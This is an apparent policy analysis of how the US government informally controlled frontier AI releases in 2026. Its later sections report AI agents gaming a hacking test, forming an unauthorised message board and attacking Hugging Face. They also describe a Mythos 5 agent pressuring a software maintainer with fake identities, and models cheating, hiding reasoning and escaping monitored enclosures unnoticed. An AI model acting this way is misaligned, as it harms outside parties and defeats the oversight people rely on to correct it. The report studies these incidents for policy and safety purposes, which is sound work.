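In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a public rule for exporting AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule. It put the weights of some advanced models on the list of controlled technologies under the code 4E091. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing the rule, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the entry for weights as unenforced, though some accounts treat the rule as already rescinded.

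Even in full force, the rule would not have justified the June letter. It covered weights and did not settle whether a model that people use remotely counts as technology. Alder might have needed a licence to install Heron on a server abroad, but customers abroad could have kept using the copy in the United States. The rule's advantage was that developers could read it before they released anything. BIS could still give such notice. Mayer Brown suggests that once the bureau identifies the technical features that concern it, it could publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items with no permanent place on the control list.

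### Why no court decided the question

The Export Control Reform Act makes decisions like Lutnick's hard to challenge. U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts most work under the Act from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that govern rulemaking and judicial review. A company therefore cannot bring the usual lawsuit asking a judge to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary. Section 4817 still requires public notice and comment, but the exemption removes the normal way to enforce that requirement.

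An earlier export law had a similar exemption. ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, concluded that licensing decisions under that law were "final and unreviewable". The National Academies found a few narrow exceptions, mostly for companies the department had already accused of a violation. By analogy, Anthropic could perhaps have ignored the letter and defended itself when the government sought penalties. Few companies would take that risk, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

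On 23 June, an Anthropic customer sued in a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is an American company with employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the Act, a claim that does not depend on the Administrative Procedure Act in the same way. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

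The government can therefore use the same legal theory again without a court having ruled on it. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can begin to function as a rule before anyone has written one. A short-lived control is particularly hard to challenge in court because it may end before a judge can hear the case.

### Export letters as a standing approval system

Lutnick's letter arrived three days after release, so it first worked as an order to halt. For the next 18 days, it also legally required Anthropic to get approval for foreign access. Anthropic faced penalties for going ahead without approval and had to keep waiting if officials did not answer. This was much stricter than the executive order's voluntary review.

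The government could use such letters as the threat behind a voluntary system. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers stay outside the executive order's process, and that the industry now knows this. A developer therefore has good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory, even if its lawyers think the letter was unlawful, because it would lose customers within days and might need months to win in court.

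As a permanent approval system, however, export law has large gaps. It covers foreign nationals, and Americans lost access to the models under the June letter only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. If Alder checked its customers' citizenship and residence, it could comply with an identical letter and still offer Heron to most people in the United States. An American criminal could then use Heron to attack an American hospital. The provisions Lutnick cited concern harm from technology reaching foreign powers, so they are a poor basis for judging whether a model is safe for the American public.

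Export controls also would not cover every kind of release. A letter could keep Alder's foreign staff from using an unreleased model, but it would not stop American staff from using it. Once Alder had published Heron's weights, the exclusion for published software would probably apply to them.

The June letters also lacked most of what an approval process needs. Lutnick set no test that Anthropic could pass and no date for a decision. The four House members had to ask what would end the controls and who would decide. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government has no standard process for evaluating these risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The list of approved organisations on 26 June was a partial remedy, but it came two weeks into the shutdown and did not help Fable users.

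BIS could fix some of these problems by publishing technical thresholds, licensing criteria and deadlines for its decisions. Developers would then know in advance which models needed permission for foreign use. But the scheme would still depend on the disputed claim that using a model over the internet is an export. The Remote Access Security Act could settle that dispute if enacted, though only for foreign users. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and potentially license them.

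## June to December 2026: releases cleared case by case

On 26 June 2026, while Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public. It did so at the White House's request, and no export letter or other legal order required it. OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days later, after what it called a green light from the government. The administration has since written a secret framework for reviewing models and obtained voluntary safety promises from six companies.

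### GPT-5.6 waits for a green light

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, including at White House meetings with Sam Altman in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer. Then two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The government had acted against Fable 5 only after its release.

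Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved it. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report in The Information that Altman told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Such approval works like a permit for each sale, whereas a company that only discloses its list still decides who is on it. Approval is probably closer to the truth, since two news reports support it and OpenAI had good reason to use mild words in public while it was still waiting for consent.

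Sol's hacking skills gave officials some reason for caution. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a benchmark of exploiting software flaws, while generating about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

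OpenAI complied because it considered this the best route to a wide release within weeks, but it objected to the process. It said this kind of government control over access should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. The Center for American Progress notes that Altman called the request "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. The request therefore delayed public release by 13 days.

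On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had by then held talks with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

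If officials asked for those changes, they went beyond Executive Order 14409, which does not authorize them to demand product changes. Anthropic had also added a new classifier to Fable 5 before the Commerce Department lifted its controls. In both cases officials seem to have negotiated over safeguards, as a licensing agency would, but without a published standard for how good the safeguards had to be.

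Although the framework did not yet exist, officials had about a month with GPT-5.6 before its release to partners, close to the order's maximum of 30 days. But the order does not limit how long the partner stage can last, so OpenAI could not tell in advance when it would end.

### Choosing the first users

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) suggested that officials intended to keep choosing who gets early access. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future rollouts.

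That week the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies jointly find and repair software flaws. An anonymous source told CNBC that it would also let the White House decide which companies get new models. One argument for combining the two roles is that officials who know where the most dangerous flaws are can direct the best tools there. But early access is also a commercial advantage. Suppose that Alder, the company in the earlier example, wants to preview its model Heron with five makers of hospital software, and officials accept only three. The other two must wait while their competitors repair and improve their products, and the executive order gives them no way to appeal.

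A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases, telling CNBC that companies take part in testing and meetings by choice and that they alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is correct as a matter of law under the executive order, but it is hard to accept as an account of what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had wanted to release it on a different date and much more widely. The claims about Gold Eagle are less certain because they come from anonymous sources describing plans, at a time when the administration had not finished its framework.

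Chinese competition also gave officials a reason to keep reviews short. On 17 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had lobbied against the May draft of the order, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." American reviews don't delay Chinese models, so the longer a review lasts, the more likely it is that attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere while American defenders are still waiting for the reviewed model.

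### The unpublished framework

On 29 July, three days before the executive order's deadline, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the voluntary framework was close to final. Hess added that basic points were still unclear, including how the review process would work, which models it would cover and whether participation was truly voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and chose not to publish it.

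It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked, among other things, who had been allowed to read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a rule could cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' cooperation and had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch.

There is a reasonable case for the National Security Agency (NSA) keeping its exact hacking tests secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the agency most. This argument doesn't apply to the framework's deadlines, criteria for choosing partners or procedure for settling disagreements, which officials could publish without helping hackers.

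Secrecy also makes it harder to check the NSA's work. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists points out that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. It argues that this weakens the framework's credibility because no outsider validates the result.

The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, could provide a second opinion. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers never released, according to The Next Web. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards removed so testers can measure what the models themselves can do. But CAISI's testing has no basis in statute, and CAISI cannot block a release.

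The main question for developers is what they must do to satisfy the government. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, complained on 26 June that nobody knew. It argued that even the administration did not seem to know which safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. The August framework may have answered this for the developers who have read it, but a start-up that has not seen it would still have to guess.

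### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

The administration's next steps were more public and less demanding. On 29 September Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

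In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Without a law behind it, such an organisation could bind only the companies that chose to join.

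The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated".

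The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance with the accord.

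The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The June reviews focused on people using models to attack computers. The accord also covers what a model might do without a user's instruction.

The deadline for hiring auditors has no legal force. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", and Stan confirms that the pledges are still voluntary. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise to the White House but not a law. Officials could respond by criticising the company publicly or by using powers they already hold, such as export controls. Courts might find some kinds of informal pressure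 unlawful.

Even a company that meets the deadline does not need an auditor's consent to release a model. The agreement sets no date for auditors to finish their work. Alder could sign the same pledge, hire an auditor on 31 December and release Heron on 1 March before the auditor reached a conclusion. The company also selects the auditor, which could give the auditor a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract. Audits could still uncover problems that officials would otherwise miss, and the board reviews may make those problems harder for executives to ignore.

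The accord deals with how companies manage safety internally. Government access to particular models before release falls under the secret framework, so the accord's mild terms do not show that officials have relaxed their control over releases.

### What happened to each model

The table compares the two June releases with several later ones. "Standing arrangement" means an agreement or promise that would give officials access to a developer's models in general. "Not established" means it is unclear whether the government reviewed that model.

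| Model | Standing arrangement | Government access before release | Length | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic agreed to give access before and after major releases | Yes, including tests of the safeguards | Not established | None known at launch; later an export licence for foreign users, then a new classifier and promises about future models | Released on 9 June and offline from 12 June; controls lifted on 30 June |
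| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI agreed to give access before and after major releases | Yes | About a month before the preview, then 13 days | About 20 partners at first; "many changes" during talks | Limited preview on 26 June; public release on 9 July |
| GPT-6 models | Same as for GPT-5.6 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Released |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Same as for Fable 5, plus the June promise of early access to models with major new security capabilities | Not established | Not established | Not established | Released |
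| Gemini 4 | Google DeepMind signed a testing agreement in May 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Released |
| Muse Wonder | Not established; Meta signed the September accord, which is not a testing agreement | Not established | Not established | Not established | Released |
| US open-weight models | Depends on the developer | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

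The June cases show that the government was willing to delay or interrupt major releases by two competing companies, but not that its control was steadily increasing. Anthropic faced a legal order with penalties, while OpenAI, two weeks later, received a request and lost less time. This could mean that the process was becoming milder and more regular, but it could equally mean that officials no longer needed an order because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.

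Because of the standing arrangements, officials probably saw at least some of the later models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before the public did. But officials can have access to a model without deciding whether it is released. For example, CAISI can test Gemini 4 under a voluntary agreement without Google having to wait for an answer. The table does not show that control tightened after July, because it contains no evidence that developers delayed these later releases until officials agreed, or changed them to win that agreement.

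It also does not show that control has loosened. A developer under confidential review might move its launch by three weeks without announcing a delay, because it had never announced the original date. The GPT-5.6 case was unusually visible because Altman complained publicly. If the August framework made reviews more predictable, companies may have built them into their schedules, and their launches would look normal to outsiders.

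Open-weight models would be a particularly useful test. A government using informal reviews to manage risk would have more reason to intervene before an open release than before a hosted one, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Is this de facto licensing?

The Foundation for American Innovation piece argues that the executive order created a system of prior approval that is voluntary in name only. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and saw the removal of Fable 5 and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as proof. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) similarly described a "shadow AI policy" on 18 June, in which the White House shapes the industry through individual interventions without clear rules.

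The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues most fully that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step created one. In its account, the controls on Anthropic's models implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was "voluntary" only in name. The government's go-ahead in July completed the pattern, it says, because a public release had now followed official permission.

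The agreement between the two think tanks is somewhat persuasive because they have different political leanings. Conner's Lawfare article should not count as a third independent source, since he also wrote the Center for American Progress piece.

Conner objects to government power over releases when it is secret and has no limits. He accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. He gives a hypothetical example in which officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public might never learn of it if it did, because officials need not publish the list of partners or their reasons for choosing them.

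Neither the order's clause against licensing nor the White House's statement that companies make their own decisions is strong evidence of what the government does in practice, though defenders of the administration can cite both. Officials used export law ten days after Trump signed the order, despite the clause. The White House's statement is also hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

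The short delays are a better argument. OpenAI waited 13 days, compared with an average of two months for a filing in Beijing, and neither American case ended in a permanent refusal. These outcomes suggest the burden has been fairly light so far, at least for companies with direct access to cabinet members. The practice could still be licensing, because an agency can issue a permit quickly and still have the power to withhold it. Delay also does more harm when a company cannot predict its length. Alder could plan around a fixed two-week review, but it could not promise customers a launch date if clearance might take two weeks or two months.

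Another objection is that a developer that waits for officials is not necessarily acting out of fear. Developers sometimes hold models back for their own reasons, as Anthropic did when it decided, before any official asked, not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the voluntary review, and government consent may protect a company's reputation if something later goes wrong.

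This does not explain GPT-5.6, though. OpenAI had a finished model, wanted to release it openly on 26 June and believed its safeguards were good enough. No law prevented the release, but OpenAI waited until officials agreed. That is de facto licensing in the ordinary sense, whether OpenAI mainly feared an export letter or wanted to keep good relations with the White House.

There is less support for the broader claim that the United States now has a licensing *system* for frontier models. The Center for American Progress says that the president determines the standards models must meet and when companies may release them. But its main examples date from June and July, before the framework was final, and it has not seen the framework. The framework might require developers to wait for an answer in every case, or it might let them go ahead after a deadline, which would make the review much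 less like a licence.

Publishing the procedural parts of the framework would resolve much of this disagreement. So would seeing how the government responded if a developer released a covered model despite an official request to wait. The White House's description of the review as voluntary would look much more accurate if the government did nothing, but few companies would accept that description again if the developer received an export letter the next day.

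## July to December 2026: laboratory incidents and the limits of testing

On 7 July 2026 the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for public release. At the time, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves using software tools, on its own computers. On 8 July these agents set up an unauthorised message board, and by 11 July hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

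Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident while testing models that developers had already released. The two incidents raise doubts about how much officials can learn before a release and whether release is the right time to intervene.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents with impossible tasks usually started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200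 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents' written reasoning suggests they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway, though a few refused. The effort gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

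OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and planned remedies. The investigators could not question the research model. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack, and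 they could not rule out that it misled them. These limits leave some doubt about why the agents acted as they did, but OpenAI's account confirms the main events.

### Why approval of releases would have missed it

About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off. OpenAI would never have applied to release the research model, so an agency with power over releases would have had no decision to make about it. Officials reviewed GPT-5.6, but refusing its release would not have stopped OpenAI from testing it internally.

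OpenAI ran the tests without the standing instructions, filters and automated reviewers that come with the models it sells. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's normal set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A model may therefore be more dangerous in the laboratory than after release, which is the opposite of the assumption behind a release rule.

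OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may benefit from hindsight, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

One OpenAI team had seen earlier signs in late May, when it noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board. A duty to report incidents to a regulator might have helped more than release approval, but only if staff had recognised what they were seeing. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

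The gap between internal and public models may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased ones can be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

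The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how many employees share these fears. But stronger internal models certainly exist, since an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

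Release approval could widen this gap. A developer that expected a refusal could keep the model in-house and sell what it produces. Some of the people Mills describes see a version of this as a solution, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit through specialised products. This would keep the models away from criminals, but the models would still run in the setting where the Hugging Face attack began.

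Any of the bills now before Congress would have to cover internal use explicitly to reach a case like this one. Approving each internal experiment would hardly be practical when a single test involves tens of thousands of agents. Standing rules would be easier to apply. OpenAI, for example, now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inspector could check whether a company follows such a rule without judging whether a particular model is safe.

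### What government testers have examined

AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. AISI reported that K3 trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability.

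The table shows some of the main government tests of 2026.

| Model | Testers | Conditions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Simulated attacks with many steps | Significant improvement over earlier models |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Simulated attacks with many steps | Second model to complete one of the attacks from start to finish |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government and AISI, among others | Before release; attempts to get past the safeguards | No universal jailbreak |
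| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | After release; open internet, hacking filters off | 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Simulated environments | More unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain than earlier OpenAI models |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | AISI | Pre-release version, safeguards off | Escaped the weakest simulated enclosure unnoticed in 45 percent of attempts |

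The terms of these voluntary tests can differ between models. An agency deciding on a release would need to test the model both without its safeguards and as a finished product, to learn what a customer could make it do.

The tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 attempts.

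In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Some of the instructions were faulty and led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some attempts with sound instructions. AISI had never before seen a model target real people in this way. By then Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos 5 for more than six weeks, apart from the June shutdown. The known testing before its launch mainly covered what people might make the model do, rather than what it might do without being asked, as happened in July.

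Testing can therefore be dangerous in itself. A law requiring more testing of powerful models with their safeguards off would also need to set security standards for the testers. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

### Models that recognise, cheat or exceed a test

A test before release is useful only if the model behaves during the test much as it would after release. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two ways such a test can fail. A model may deliberately underperform, so that its developer releases it with too few safeguards. Or it may seem cooperative during testing and behave differently once it has wide access to a company's systems.

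Models can often work out a lot about where they are. In April 2026 AISI reported on an open-source agent it had placed in an isolated test environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.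 This is sensible, because a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake could do damage after release.

Cheating creates a different error by making a model look more capable than it is. Every model that AISI had tested for cheating by July attempted it, for example by exploiting a weakness in the task instead of solving it. Asking the models about it did not reliably reveal the cheating, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A regulator that relied on scores alone might refuse to approve a model because of an ability it does not have.

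Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping too soon. They usually limit the computing power that an agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. If Heron, the model in the earlier example, failed to break into a simulated hospital network within the testers' limit, a criminal group using ten times as much computing power might still succeed with it.

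According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concluded that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder. The report drew on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries.

### Monitoring after release

If tests before release are unreliable, an agency could approve a model on condition that the developer monitors it in use. Developers often have a second AI model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how this oversight might weaken.

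On 2 December, AISI published results from its pre-deployment testing of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In one experiment, researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. This matters because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot catch a plan that the model never writes down.

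In another experiment, the researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The experiment does not show how often models hide their reasoning when they are not told to.

The researchers also asked models to escape from simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for models tested earlier and 32 percent for an unidentified newer model. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated steps.

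These results make monitoring a weaker condition for approval, but it still has some value. The enclosure was the easiest to leave, the model's safeguards were off, and the monitor had no access to the model's reasoning. A developer that used stronger enclosures and read the reasoning would probably catch more. But the trend is a problem for any approval meant to last for years, because an agency might approve a monitoring system that works on this year's model and fails on an update.

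### Safeguards that fail after approval

A model can also become more dangerous after release if someone finds a way around its safeguards. The UK government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that every system tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but several hours is not enough to stop a determined attacker.

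In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Fable 5's safeguards held up in testing before launch, then failed in a narrower way within three days of release. When no tester gets past a model's safeguards, the result therefore reflects the testers' time and skill as well as the model.

A developer can add a new filter to a hosted model, but not to copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. In October, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Removing it worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training could undo the effect. A reviewer of an open release should therefore give most weight to what the model can do without its safeguards.

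### When testing led to changes

Testing has also led developers to change their models. OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 before its public launch, though it is unclear how many of the changes came from test results. A test after Fable 5's first release led Anthropic to add its new filter before the model returned. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

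The Hugging Face incident, which began as a test, had a larger effect. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also expanded training that rewards a model for stopping when a task is impossible. But in late September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so a developer that finds a fault before launch may not know how to fix it.

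None of these changes required a power to refuse a release. Anthropic faced a legal order, but OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 under a voluntary arrangement and halted its own training after an embarrassing public incident. A power to refuse would matter most if a developer disputed a finding or decided to launch anyway.

### Which findings could justify a refusal

Suppose Alder applies to release Heron, and testers watch the model complete a break-in to a simulated hospital network. This is strong evidence of ability, because a model can hide a skill but cannot complete the attack without having it. The testers would still need to read the record to make sure Heron had not cheated. If Alder wanted to publish the weights, this finding might be enough for the agency to refuse. If Alder planned to host the model, the agency would also have to show that ordinary customers could get the same help despite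 the safeguards.

A bypass alone could not justify a refusal, for the reason Anthropic gave in June. The agency would need to show that the bypass was repeatable and gave attackers significantly more than they could get elsewhere. Even then, refusing the release might not help for long. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A refusal based on hacking ability might therefore give hospitals several months to repair their software.

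Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for is harder to judge. If Heron attacked outsiders while running with the safeguards customers would get, the agency would have good grounds to refuse approval. If it did so only when its filters were off and its task was faulty, as in some of AISI's July tests, the result would be weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. It would justify more testing, and the agency would have a better case for restricting Alder's internal use of Heron than for blocking the public release of a filtered version.

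Signs that Heron recognised the test would weaken any reassuring result without showing that the model was dangerous. A low score from a short test would be similarly inconclusive. With only this evidence, an agency that required proof of safety could approve almost no models, but if it required proof of danger before refusing one, it would sometimes approve a dangerous model.

The time available also limits what an agency can establish. METR wants investigations of serious misbehaviour to trace its cause in training and check whether the developer's planned fix would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says such an investigation could take weeks or months. Within the executive order's 30 days, officials might confirm that Heron had attacked a hospital without being told to, but they would probably not know whether Alder's fix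 had removed the cause.

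## The law that a mandatory requirement would need

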